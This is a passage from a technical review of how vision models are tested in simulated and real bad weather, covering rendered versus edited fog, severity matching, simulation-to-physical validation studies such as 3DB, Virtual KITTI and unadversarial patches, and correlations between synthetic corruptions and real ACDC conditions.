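Effects made in 3D software can also be close to image edits. In *RobustCLEVR*, Drenkow and Unberath (2023) used Blender to add eight corruptions, including clouds, glare, blur and noise, to scenes of simple shapes on a plain surface, with 10,000 scenes per experiment. They tested six object-centric models, which learn to divide a scene into objects without labels. They acknowledge that applying the corruptions late in the rendering process limits the realism. They did not make a second set with ordinary image edits, so the results can't show whether using Blender made a difference.

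Some datasets combine rendered weather and image edits in the same picture. In *SCOPE* (2024), a collection of driving scenes from CARLA, a separate program adds the falling rain, while CARLA's weather system makes the road wet. To separate their effects, a tester would need two more versions of each scene, one with only the falling rain and one with only the wet road.

### Rendered weather over identical drone flights

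Two recent datasets render weather in the engine and keep the rest of the scene fixed. *SimD3* (2026) includes fog and snow over identical layouts of drones and other objects. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch present a larger dataset in *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of cameras that watch for drones over cities. They took 15 sequences from SynDroneVision, their earlier simulated dataset, and re-rendered frames in different weather and seasons. In the resulting 55,187 images, the drone, camera and buildings are exactly where they were in the clear originals.

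Lenhard and colleagues contrast their simulated rain with an existing test set that lays streaks evenly over real photographs. In those photographs, the streaks don't vary with distance, the sunlight and sharp shadows remain, and parts of the sky and water have unnatural colours. The simulator places the rain inside the scene, and Lenhard and colleagues dimmed the sun, thickened the clouds and made the colours cooler to match. But they adjusted the brightness of the drops by eye for each sequence, and left out drops on the lens and sensor noise. They compare the two kinds of rain only visually, and report no detector scores on the edited photographs.

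They did measure how much the rendered weather hurt seven detectors that had not trained on it. With a box counted as correct if its IoU was at least 0.25, snow lowered mAP by 8.1 points and fog by 6.2. The share of drones that the detectors missed rose by 15.8 points in snow and 12.7 in fog, while false alarms hardly changed. Rain did less harm, and falling leaves mainly caused false alarms.

Each foggy frame has a clear partner, so a different flight path or background can't explain these losses. Light and colour can explain part of them, because the researchers changed both along with the fog. The snow result also includes a change of season, since snow appears only in the winter scenes and the clear partners come from the original dataset, where the trees have green leaves.

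The design may also exaggerate all the performance losses. The detectors were trained on the original dataset, and Lenhard and colleagues chose the 15 sequences without regard to which ones were in its training set. Some of the clear frames used for comparison were therefore probably training images, on which detectors tend to do unusually well. A fairer baseline would use clear frames from flights not used in training.

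The study used real drone footage to measure the effect of adding the weather images to the training set, which made the set 37% larger. On one public collection, the added images raised the mAP of the seven detectors by 10.4 to 14.1 points at an IoU threshold of 0.5. On a second, four detectors improved and three got worse. On a third, where scores were already high, the share of drones that the detectors missed fell by an average of 4.4 percentage points, but the share of their detections that were false rose from 2.6% to 4.6%.

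Using a detector designed for drones in front of trees, the researchers tested whether the weather or the extra images helped. They replaced ordinary simulated images with weather images and kept the total the same. The swap gave no consistent benefit on the three public collections. On their own summer recording from one fixed camera, it raised mAP from 0.743 to an average of 0.787 over five training runs, close to the 0.794 from adding the weather images instead. Variety therefore helped on that recording, while on the public collections the weather images worked better as an addition than as a replacement.

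These experiments don't test whether a drop in performance in simulated fog predicts a drop in real fog. The real footage showed mainly clear or overcast skies, and Lenhard and colleagues say they still need recordings in bad weather. Images can be useful for training a detector without being a good test of it. The detectors may have improved because they learned from the new images to cope with bare trees or dull light, which also appeared in the real recordings.

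In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on edited weather and tested them on rendered weather. They rendered each of 254 test scenes in CARLA in clear daylight, in rain, in fog and at night. For training, they used a generative model to edit the weather in other clear CARLA images, then removed images in which objects had disappeared. They report that this training made detectors more robust. If they had also edited the 254 clear test images, they could have compared each detector's performance on rendered and edited fog in the same scenes.

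### Matching the severity

A fair comparison needs two fogs of equal strength, but different definitions of equal strength pair up different images.

SSIM, which Kar and colleagues used, compares small patches of two images by their average brightness, contrast and pattern. Blending a patch with even fog leaves its pattern unchanged. Ignoring two small constants in the definition, the SSIM between the clear and foggy patch is then

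2mm′ / (m² + m′²) × 2t / (1 + t²)

where m and m′ are the patch's average brightness before and after, and t is the transmission.

Suppose half of a picture shows a parked car and road 10 metres away, and the other half shows a cyclist and houses 50 metres away. Each half has an average brightness of 0.4, the airlight is 0.9, and the fog has a visibility of 100 metres. With the fog equation, the SSIM is 0.92 in the near half and 0.34 in the far half, or 0.63 on average. A flat fog, which has the same t everywhere, gives the same average SSIM when t = 0.43, but matching the visibility of the cyclist requires t = 0.22.

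Consider a detector that finds an object only if it keeps at least 30% of its clear contrast:

| Fog | t at the car | t at the cyclist | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog equation | 0.74 | 0.22 | Car only |
| Flat fog, equal SSIM | 0.43 | 0.43 | Both |
| Flat fog, equal visibility of the cyclist | 0.22 | 0.22 | Neither |

Fog that thickens with distance seems harder for the detector than flat fog when the two are compared by SSIM, but easier when they are compared by the visibility of the cyclist. Both comparisons use the same two fog methods and the same detector.

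The tester could instead strengthen the flat fog until the detector misses as many objects as it does with the fog equation. No such setting exists for this detector, because flat fog hides either both objects or neither. Real detectors fail more gradually, so a setting with an equal loss usually exists, but the two fogs may still hide different objects. The match also holds only for the detector that the tester used to set it. A detector that needs only 20% of the clear contrast, for example, would find both objects in every row of the table. Once the tester has made the losses equal for one model, the tester can no longer use that model to determine which fog is harder.

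CURE-TSR matches severities by what people can see, with each condition adjusted so that level 1 has no visible effect on the signs and level 5 makes small, distant signs nearly impossible to see. Yet for most of the recognition methods in the 2017 study, performance in rain fell most steeply between clean images and level 1, so a change that people hardly notice can have a large effect on a model.

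The mix of severities matters too, even when the method stays the same. Drenkow and Unberath first drew the strength of their clouds evenly between 0 and 0.3. They then drew it from a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.3, which favours low values but has no upper limit. About a third of its values are above 0.3, so the average strength rises from 0.15 to 0.24. Two of their models changed places as a result:

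| Model | mIoU, even distribution | mIoU, half-normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| IODINE | 39.5% | 32.8% |
| GENESISv2 | 38.4% | 35.7% |

The lead is small with the even distribution but clearly larger than the uncertainty with the half-normal distribution. Researchers who used one distribution for rendered clouds and the other for edited clouds could mistake this reversal for an effect of the rendering.

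The safest course is to test each method at many strengths and compare the resulting curves in full. For fog, the tester can also match the transmission at each object and compare objects at the same distance, so they don't have to choose one number for the whole image.

### One street, three fogs

A clean experiment would start with a clear rendered street and its depth map and labels. The tester would then make three foggy versions:

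1. Fog from the renderer, with a known attenuation coefficient β.
2. Fog from the fog equation, using the clear image, the exact depth map, and the same β and airlight.
3. A flat 2D pattern like the one in ImageNet-C, at several strengths.

All versions need the same simulated camera. The tester should add the fog before the tone curve and the sensor noise after the fog, or differences in processing will look like differences in weather. Comparing fog from the equation with fog from the pattern shows the effect of distance, if the equation is also tested with a patchy airlight. Comparing the renderer with the equation shows the effect of everything else, such as softer edges and halos around lamps. Rendering the fog under both a sunny and an overcast sky would separate the effect of the fog from that of the change in daylight.

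The result could depend on the choice of renderer. CARLA's fog follows the fog equation, apart from thinning with height, so its agreement with the edited fog near the ground would show little more than that both programs use the same formula. Comparing the edited fog with a path tracer's output is a more demanding test.

Exact depth is already available for adding fog to images. *FogDrive* has it for CARLA streets, and *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* describes fog computed on Synscapes, a set of street scenes rendered with film-industry methods. The second paper describes the result as far more realistic than Foggy Cityscapes. However, the two datasets differ in their street images as well as their depth maps, so better depth may not be the only reason for the added realism.

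The tester should score many models and compare how much their scores drop from the clear version, not their raw scores. Models that are good in all conditions will make the raw scores for any two fogs seem to agree. A correlation from only a few models is also very uncertain. If the drops in two fogs have a correlation of 0.8 across 10 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.95. With 30 models, it runs from about 0.62 to 0.90.

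Existing work supplies different parts of this experiment:

| Study | Rendered effects | Edits that use depth | Edits without depth | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kar and colleagues | None | Blur | Blur | Models that predict surface directions |
| Temel and colleagues | None | None | Rain, snow, haze | Sign recognition |
| Drenkow and Unberath | Clouds, blur and others, added late | None | None | Six object-centric models |
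| Lenhard and colleagues | Rain, fog, snow, leaves | None | Rain, as examples only | Seven drone detectors |
| Gurbindo and colleagues | Rain, fog, night | None | Rain, fog, night, in training only | Three object detectors |
| Xie and colleagues | Path-traced fog | Fog | None | Networks that remove fog |

Xie and colleagues come closest to comparing how rendered fog and image-space fog affect detectors. Their dataset has 500 street scenes, each lit by daylight alone and again with street lamps and headlights added. For each kind of lighting, they rendered a clear image and three fogs, with visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres, and saved the depth and labels. They also had versions of the same scenes with fog generated from the equation, but they compared the two kinds of fog only as training material and did not measure how much each one lowered the scores of ordinary detectors.

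Finishing the experiment would require adding the flat pattern and running a few dozen models on all three versions. With one flat-fog image for each rendered-fog image, each model would process 9,000 foggy images, far fewer than ImageNet-C contains. Scenes with lamps and headlights would probably show the largest differences, since the fog equation is least accurate for bright lights.

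## Simulated scenes rebuilt in the physical world

Researchers can check whether a simulation predicts how a model behaves outdoors by running the same model on a physical scene and on a virtual copy of it. This is more direct than comparing two kinds of artificial fog, which can't show whether either one predicts outdoor behavior. Some researchers look for failures in a simulator and then rebuild those scenes with physical objects, while others start from a real recording and then build the virtual copy.

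### From a virtual room to a real one

Leclerc and colleagues tested whether the failures that 3DB finds also occur in a physical room. They made a 3D model of a studio, matching its shapes and materials to reference photographs. For the lighting, they used an image that stores how much light arrives from each direction. They also needed physical objects with matching 3D models. Some came from YCB, a set of household objects with ready-made models, and they bought the rest online and scanned them.

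They rendered each object in the virtual room in many positions and orientations, and ran the classifier ResNet-18 on the images. For each object they picked ten renders, five that the classifier had labelled correctly and five incorrectly. To rebuild a scene, they put the object roughly in place and opened a phone app that laid a see-through copy of the render over the live camera view. They moved things until the two lined up, then took the photograph.

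Leclerc and colleagues used eight objects, for a total of 80 photographs: 40 of scenes the classifier had got right in simulation and 40 of scenes it had got wrong. In 85% of cases, or about 68 photographs, the classifier was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both.

The classifier got half of the renders right and half wrong, which makes this figure easier to interpret. If its results on the renders were unrelated to its results on the photographs, and it got a share a of the photographs right, agreement would be 0.5a + 0.5(1 − a), which is 50% for any a. The split is also even for each object, so differences in difficulty between objects can't alone explain the result. With randomly chosen scenes, an object that the classifier always recognises would have added perfect agreement without testing whether the renders predict results on the photographs.

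With 80 photographs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 91%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because ten photographs of the same hammer are not ten independent tests.

Leclerc and colleagues also report two figures for each object. The positive predictive value is the share of correctly classified renders for which the classifier was also right in the photograph, and the negative predictive value is the share of misclassified renders for which it was also wrong. Each figure is based on five photographs, so it can only be a multiple of 20%, and even five out of five is compatible with a true value between 48% and 100%.

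Agreement tended to be better for objects with simple, non-metallic surfaces, such as the bowl, the mug and the sandal, than for the hammer and the drill. The samples are small, but the difference has a plausible physical cause. Scanning an object from photographs doesn't capture how metallic or shiny its surface is, and tends to record reflections as part of its colour. A bright reflection on the scanned hammer would then stay in the same place on the metal as the hammer turns. The researchers adjusted the surfaces by hand to reduce such errors. Leclerc's later thesis, *Robust Computer Vision beyond Lₚ Adversaries* (2024), proposes a cheap scanning process that captures shape and material properties together.

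The room test compares only whether the classifier was right in the render and in the photograph. If it called a mug a bucket in the render and a pill bottle in the photograph, that counts as agreement. The test also used a single classifier and a single room, and varied only the position and orientation of the objects. The researchers did not rebuild the scenes with zebra skins or unusual backgrounds, and the test included no weather effects. Repeating it in fog would require filling the room with mist and measuring the mist's density, as Xie and colleagues did with their glass box.

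### From agreement to a failure rate

An agreement of 85% may sound as if real failure rates should be close to simulated ones, but they can be very different. Let s be the share of simulated scenes in which a classifier fails, P the positive predictive value and N the negative one. The real failure rate over the same scenes is

s N + (1 − s)(1 − P)

The first term is the rate of simulated failures that also happen in reality, and the second is the rate of real failures in scenes where the simulation showed none. If P and N are both 85% and the classifier fails in 2% of simulated scenes, the real failure rate is 0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.15 = 0.164, or about 16%, eight times the simulated rate. Nine tenths of these real failures occur in scenes that the classifier handled correctly in simulation.

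Other pairs of predictive values give the same agreement in an evenly split test:

| P | N | Agreement | Real failure rate if 2% fail in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 85% | 1.4% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 16.4% |
| 70% | 100% | 85% | 31.4% |

The overall agreement is therefore compatible with a real failure rate from 1.4% to 31%. Most of the range comes from P, because 98% of the scenes are simulated successes. Forty photographs are too few to measure P precisely. Even if the classifier had been right in all 40 photographs based on simulated successes, the true failure rate in such scenes could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence.

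The calculation also assumes that the rebuilt scenes are typical of the simulated successes and failures they came from. If a tester picks renders that the classifier got right with high confidence, P will probably be too high for simulated successes in general. Drawing the scenes at random from each group avoids this.

N matters more to someone who uses a simulator to look for weaknesses. If N is 85%, then 17 of every 20 failures found in simulation also occur in the physical room, so they are worth investigating. The room experiment supports using 3DB to find weaknesses much better than it supports using it to estimate how often a model will fail.

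### Objects designed to be recognised

In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) used image-space corruptions, engine-rendered weather and physical photographs. Several of them also worked on 3DB, but here they were testing a way to improve recognition. They point out that the people who run a vision system can often change the objects it has to recognize, as when a drone operator repaints the landing pad.

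Salman and colleagues reversed the method used to make adversarial examples. Let x be an image, y its correct label, f the model, and L the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. An attacker looks for a small change δ that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible, whereas Salman and colleagues looked for a change that makes it as small as possible. Since nobody can control every pixel that a camera records, they limited the change to a printed patch or the surface pattern of an object.

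To design a patch for the class "tiger", a program pastes a random pattern onto a photograph of a tiger at a random position, angle and size. It calculates how each pixel of the patch should change to reduce the loss, adjusts the pixels slightly, and repeats this with many photographs. To design a surface texture, the program wraps the pattern around a 3D mesh, renders the mesh in front of a random photograph, and adjusts the pattern in the same way.

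The researchers first tested the patches by adding them to photographs and then applying the corruptions from ImageNet-C. A patch covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although those corruptions had played no part in its design. Each photograph received the patch for its own correct class, so the patch served as a label that the classifier could read. The experiment therefore mainly measures how legible that label remains under noise, blur or a fog pattern, rather than how well the classifier recognises the photographed object. QR codes, which also store a label in a pattern, did worse under the same corruptions when read with ordinary QR software.

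In AirSim, Salman and colleagues tested the designed textures on a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a trailer truck. They placed each vehicle at five locations in a simulated city, photographed it from 1,000 camera positions at each location, and repeated the test in the simulator's own snow and fog. The classifier recognised the vehicles more often with the designed textures than with the original ones, both in clear air and in bad weather. To check whether a paler surface was simply easier to see, the researchers also tested a plain white warplane, and the classifier did worse on it than on the original.

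They also used AirSim for a closed-loop test, in which a model's outputs affect its next input. A simulated drone estimated the position of a landing pad from its camera image, moved towards it, and took another image. The drone landed faster and more reliably on a pad with a designed texture than on an ordinary one.

For the physical test, the researchers printed patches on an inkjet printer and taped them to two toys and two household objects. They photographed each object with a phone in 18 poses, once with the patch and once without. These are the numbers of photographs that ResNet-18 classified correctly, worked out from the published percentages:

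| Object | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 4 of 18 (22%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Eggnog container | 4 of 18 (22%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Coffee pot | 7 of 18 (39%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Toy warplane | 12 of 18 (67%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

A caption in the same paper gives 27% for the car without a patch, which would be about one more correct answer. Across all four objects, the patches raised the number of correct answers from 27 to 48 out of 72, which is very unlikely to be chance. Of the individual gains, only the racing car's is convincing. The warplane and the coffee pot each gained three correct answers, which could be chance, since three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in four.

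It is tempting to read the three sets of results as a chain, in which an idea works on corrupted photographs, then in rendered weather, and finally in the physical world. But the researchers changed the object being tested along the way:

| Test | What the researchers designed | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Altered photographs | Patches | Image-space snow, frost and fog |
| AirSim | Textures covering the whole object | Engine-rendered snow and fog |
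| Phone photographs | Patches | None |

The researchers did not test the patches in AirSim or make a physical object with any of the designed textures. The phone photographs show that printed patches can still help under ordinary light and through a real camera, but not whether the textures that helped in AirSim's fog would help in physical fog. To find out, the researchers would have had to test the same design on the same object in both kinds of fog.

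Salman and colleagues used their phone photographs to check whether a change improved accuracy on average, while the 3DB room test checked whether individual renders predicted the results for individual photographs. A simulator could predict the average effect of a patch correctly and still be wrong about which poses will fail.

### Virtual copies of real recordings

Starting with a real recording means nobody has to arrange objects to match a render, because the physical result already exists. *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (Gaidon, Wang and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early dataset of this kind, Virtual KITTI. It copies five videos from KITTI, a collection recorded from a car in Karlsruhe, Germany, mostly in sunshine.

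The original recordings included the camera's path and the positions of other cars, measured by satellite navigation and a laser scanner. A program used these measurements to place cars and the main roads in the game engine Unity. The researchers added trees, buildings and side roads by hand, and adjusted the sunlight by comparing shadows and brightness with the real video. Each virtual world took about one person-day to build. They then rendered the same drive with the camera turned to either side, and also in the morning, at sunset, under cloud, in fog and in heavy rain.

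The argument for using these copies is that if a model performs about equally well on a real video and its clear copy, the copy is a reasonable substitute for the video. The difference in the model's performance between the clear and foggy copies then estimates how fog would affect its performance on that street.

Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020), in *Virtual KITTI 2*, rebuilt the copies with a newer version of Unity and more realistic lighting and materials, leaving the shapes and movements unchanged. They ran a program that detects cars and tracks each one from frame to frame. Its tracking accuracy is

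1 − (missed cars + false detections + identity switches) / (all real cars)

where each count covers all frames, and an identity switch happens when the program confuses one car with another. The average was 91.5% on the real videos and 91.2% on the copies.

This close match is partly a result of tuning. The researchers searched for tracker settings separately for each pair of videos, and report that every pair has settings that make both scores high and similar. Other measures differ more. On the real videos, the program missed 3.4% of the cars, and 3.7% of its detections were false. On the copies, it missed 7.1% of the cars, but only 0.2% of its detections were false. The overall scores are similar because the additional misses are nearly offset by fewer false detections.

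The boxes also fitted less well on the copies, averaging 82.6% for position compared with 90.6% on the real videos. Some of this difference may come from the labels. Gaidon and colleagues note that people usually draw boxes slightly larger than the cars, while the engine's boxes fit exactly. A detector trained on boxes drawn by people would probably draw loose boxes too, which would lower its score on the copies.

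The gap between real and rendered video was much larger in training than in testing. A detector trained on the five real videos reached a tracking accuracy of 83.9% on seven other real videos, while one trained on the new copies reached 71.5%. With the older copies it reached 60.6%, so the better graphics closed about half the gap. A detector trained on real cars may recognise rendered ones easily, but a limited set of rendered cars gives a detector less to learn from.

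### When the copy changes the score more than fog does

Fog reduced tracking accuracy on the copies by 79.6 percentage points, almost entirely because the program missed cars. A gap of a few points between the real videos and the copies matters little next to a loss this large. Missing a car is a tracking error only if the car was still visible, so Gaidon and colleagues computed each car's visibility from the fog formula.

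For other tasks it matters a great deal. Cabon and colleagues ran a stereo program, which judges distance from the shift of each point between two side-by-side cameras, and a program that estimates distance from a single camera. The stereo figures below are averages over the five scenes, and the single-camera error is the average error as a share of the true distance:

| Measure | Real video | Clear copy | Foggy copy |
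|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy | 91.5% | 91.2% | about 12% |
| Stereo error | 1.52 pixels | 1.11 pixels | 1.42 pixels |
| Single-camera error, scene 1 | 18.7% | 20.1% | 35.9% |
| Single-camera error, scene 2 | 10.8% | 22.6% | 27.5% |

The stereo program made smaller errors on the foggy copies than on the real videos in clear weather. Cabon and colleagues describe its performance on the real videos and the clear copies as similar, but its errors on the two differed by 0.41 pixels, more than the 0.31 pixels that fog added. Differences in the ground truth may explain part of this, since the renderer provides exact distances, while the laser scanner's measurements contain some error.

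In scene 2, replacing the real video with its clear copy more than doubled the single-camera error, while adding fog to the copy raised it by only another 4.9 points. The error on the older, less realistic copy of that scene was 15.7%, closer to the error on the real video. Better-looking graphics therefore don't guarantee that a model will behave more like it does on real images, and a small gap in one scene or task doesn't guarantee a small gap in another.

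A small gap in clear weather doesn't validate the weather either. In the older version of Virtual KITTI, tracking accuracy averaged 90.1% on both the real videos and the clear copies, so the match was at least as good as in the new version. Yet the two versions give very different estimates of the effect of weather and light:

| Condition | Change in tracking accuracy, older version | Newer version |
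|---|---|---|
| Fog | −72.8 points | −79.6 points |
| Rain | −29.8 points | −16.5 points |
| Morning | −6.4 points | −0.9 points |
| Overcast | −4.5 points | −0.3 points |

Both versions have the same streets and car movements, but Cabon and colleagues say they produce the conditions so differently that the results are hard to compare. A tester using the older copies would have found rain almost twice as harmful as one using the newer copies would have, and the sunny originals can't be used to tell which estimate is closer to the truth. To find out, researchers would have to record the same streets in real rain, measure the rainfall, and build a rainy copy to match.

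### Copies fitted to the recording

A team that builds virtual streets by hand can copy only a limited number of recordings, and it uses stock trees and buildings instead of the real ones. Newer methods fit the copy to the recorded images automatically. In Gaussian splatting, for example, a program represents the street as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. It adjusts their positions, shapes, colours and transparency until the rendered views match the recording, so the copy includes the street's own shopfronts and parked cars.

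This reduces the difference in appearance near the original camera's path. If a tester moves the virtual camera into another lane, it may show sides of objects that the original camera never recorded, and the program has little information about how they should look. Comparing a model's results on the recorded frames with its results on renders of the same views does not measure the resulting rendering errors.

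Changing the weather is also difficult, for much the same reason that the scanned hammer was unreliable. Unless the method separates materials from lighting, the fitted colours include the sunlight and shadows from the day of the recording. These remain when a tester adds fog, as they do in an altered photograph.

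## Comparisons with real and artificial weather

A tester can add fog to the virtual copy of a sunny street, but needs photographs of real fog to check whether the artificial fog has the same effect on a model. Those photographs almost never show the same traffic as the artificial version, so researchers compare groups of models. They score each model in real and artificial weather and check whether the models that do well in one also do well in the other.

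### Fifteen corruptions against four real conditions

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made this comparison for semantic segmentation. They ran Cityscapes-trained models on Cityscapes validation photographs altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. They used only severity 3, because earlier researchers had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. They then ran the same models on ACDC, the Swiss collection of photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night.

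Sakaridis and colleagues recorded ACDC with a GoPro camera over several days of driving. Each recording shows only one of four conditions (fog, night, rain or snow), so the fog recordings were made in daytime without rain or snow. They kept the stretches where the condition was intense and picked about 1,000 images of each condition. The camera was in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so a model may also have to handle images taken through wet glass.

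For Cityscapes, Agnihotri and colleagues list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from the image. The combinations range from UNet, proposed in 2015, to InternImage, proposed in 2023. Some of them ran at two crop sizes, and the researchers do not say how many results each plot contains. These are the correlations between artificial and real mIoU:

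| Artificial condition | Real condition | Pearson correlation | Squared | Model pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.75 | 83% |
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.58 | 77% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.46 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 0.12 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 0.07 | 59% |

Based on the squared correlations, scores in artificial fog account for only 12% of the variation between models in real fog, while the mean score over all 15 corruptions accounts for 58% of the variation across ACDC. The last column estimates how often two random models would rank in the same order in both tests, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

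Suppose the scores in real fog have a standard deviation of 10 points. Someone who guesses the average for every model will typically be off by 10 points. Knowing each model's score in artificial fog reduces this error only slightly, to 9.4 points. The same calculation gives an error of 6.5 points using the mean of all corruptions and 5.0 points using snow.

If the 26 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.53 to 0.89 for the mean and from −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. The fog result is therefore compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related. Six are different sizes of SegFormer, and five are different sizes of InternImage.

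ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, which may be why it predicts performance in real fog so badly, but the correlation alone doesn't prove this. At severity 3, the fog may also be too mild to separate good models from poor ones. The brightness result is easier to explain. That corruption makes photographs brighter, while night makes them darker, so a model that copes with overexposure may still fail on a dark street. None of the 15 corruptions is rain, so the real rain has no artificial counterpart.

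### How far the proxy can be trusted

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, and that "we do not need to go into the wild" to photograph changed conditions. They add that the corruptions are not reliable for every type of weather, a reservation that should carry more weight than they give it. ImageNet-C's fog would be little help in choosing a model for a foggy harbour. The mean of all 15 corruptions is a better guide to bad conditions in general, but it would still put almost a quarter of model pairs in the wrong order, and a larger share of pairs with similar scores.

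*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger set of tests by the same research group, repeats the claim. Across 61 object detectors, average scores on the flat corruptions correlate very strongly with those on the depth-aware corruptions of Kar and colleagues. The group therefore recommends running only the flat ones, except when studying a particular effect such as fog or motion blur. This exception matters for weather testing, because two averages over many corruptions can agree even when the fog scores don't.

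A more serious problem is that Agnihotri and colleagues report no control for clean accuracy. Artificial and real scores could rise together just because some models are better in all conditions.

The usual correction is a partial correlation, which estimates how two scores would be related among models with equal clean accuracy:

(r_AR − r_CA r_CR) / √((1 − r_CA²)(1 − r_CR²))

Here r_AR is the correlation between artificial and real scores, r_CA is the correlation between clean and artificial scores, and r_CR is the correlation between clean and real scores. If r_CA and r_CR were both 0.80, controlling for clean scores would reduce the published correlation of 0.759 to 0.33. If both were 0.87, it would fall to 0.01, and the artificial weather would add almost nothing to a test on clear photographs.

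The actual values are probably lower. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports only "some correlation" between clean and corrupted scores on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, and the network DeepLabV3 did poorly on corrupted images. Clean accuracy also doesn't fully predict accuracy in real weather, since HRNet fell to last place on the Swiss photographs. Clean accuracy may therefore explain much, but not all, of the 0.759.

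Sakaridis and colleagues have since labelled 1,503 of the clear-weather photographs from the same Swiss routes, which makes a better comparison possible. A tester could subtract each model's score in Swiss fog from its score on clear Swiss streets, do the same for Cityscapes with and without artificial fog, and correlate the two drops in score. This would remove most of the effect of the new roads and camera, which the current comparison mixes with the effect of real weather, but the effect of the windscreen would remain.

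### Earlier results with image classifiers

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already shown how much clean accuracy matters. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. Some were synthetic, including 38 image corruptions. Others used unmodified photographs from new sources, including ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original ImageNet test set with new photographs.

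Among 78 ordinary models, accuracy on the old test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. The squared correlation, after the researchers had rescaled both accuracies, was 1.00 to two decimal places. They used this trend to define effective robustness:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the original test set, acc₂ its accuracy on the new one, and β(acc₁) the accuracy that the trend predicts. Take two models from their explanation, one that falls from 80% to 75% and one that falls from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models with those starting points usually reached 70% and 82%, the first would have an effective robustness of +5 points and the second of −6, although the second is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs.

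Taori and colleagues then looked at models trained to be robust or trained on extra data. Among these models, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. Several models did very well on corruptions for their level of clean accuracy but gained nothing on ImageNetV2.

This doesn't contradict the 0.759 for segmentation. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy and Agnihotri and colleagues did not, so the two numbers measure different things. The two studies also used different real images. ImageNetV2 and the other collections in the 2020 study contain new photographs, unusual viewpoints and video frames, but none is devoted to weather. A fog corruption could fail to predict performance on those collections and still predict performance in real fog. Taori and colleagues leave this possibility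 open, and say that their result concerns averages over many corruptions.

Work published at about the same time shows that some synthetic training does carry over to some natural changes, though it does not reverse the overall finding. Hendrycks and others found that DeepAugment, a training method based on synthetic image changes, helps classifiers recognise paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. Taori and colleagues checked this and measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points on those images for DeepAugment combined with AugMix. A separate study of 40 models by Djolonga and others reached conclusions similar to those of Taori and colleagues.

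In their survey, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that older synthetic test sets fail to measure how models generalise to real images, but they still want corruption tests to become standard. It is reasonable to hold both positions as long as corruption tests supplement photographs of real conditions instead of replacing them.

### Shared rankings and shared causes

Two tests can rank models similarly even if the models fail each test for different reasons. In artificial fog, a network might mistake pale patches of the fog pattern for sky, while in real fog it might miss distant cyclists. If better-trained networks make fewer mistakes of both kinds, the two sets of scores will still correlate.

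Differences between families of models can have the same effect. Suppose half the models average 40% in both tests and the other half average 60%. Within each half, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 6 points, and a model's score on one test is unrelated to its score on the other. The overall correlation would be 0.74, close to the published figure for the mean, but neither test would help anyone choose between two models from the same half.

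Segmentation models include such families. At least nine of the 26 combinations have transformer backbones, which relate distant parts of an image to each other directly. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, models of this kind held up much better under corruptions than those with convolutional backbones, which combine neighbouring pixels. The gap also appears in real weather. In tests by Sakaridis and colleagues on the Swiss photographs, a SegFormer-based network trained only on Cityscapes scored 56.8%, 13 points above the best of the four older networks. The correlation could reflect this gap as much as any similarity between artificial and real weather.

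The snow and frost results make a common cause harder to believe. ImageNet-C's snow never settles on the ground and the Swiss photographs include snow-covered streets, yet this pair has the highest correlation. Frost, a picture of ice crystals laid over the street, looks little like fog, but results with frost predicted results in real fog better than results with artificial fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may affect models in similar ways. Alternatively, frost may be a good test of general robustness. With so few models, part of the difference between 0.680 and 0.349 could also be chance.

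One way to decide is to compare every corruption with every real condition. If artificial snow predicted real snow much better than it predicted real rain or night, that would suggest it captures something specific to snow. If it predicted all four real conditions about equally well, it would be measuring general robustness. Agnihotri and colleagues highlight just one deliberately mismatched weather pair, frost and fog, which did better than the matched one.

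A tester can also compare mistakes, for example by checking whether the networks that miss distant pedestrians in artificial fog also miss them in real fog. Training models on corrupted images is a stronger test, because it changes the supposed cause of better accuracy, which is tolerance of the corruption. Taori and colleagues found that brightness and blur were among the corruptions that best predicted accuracy on new photographs. But models trained on brightened or blurred images gained no substantial effective robustness on those photographs, so tolerance of brightness or blur probably did not cause the better models' higher accuracy.

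### Rendered weather and real driving data

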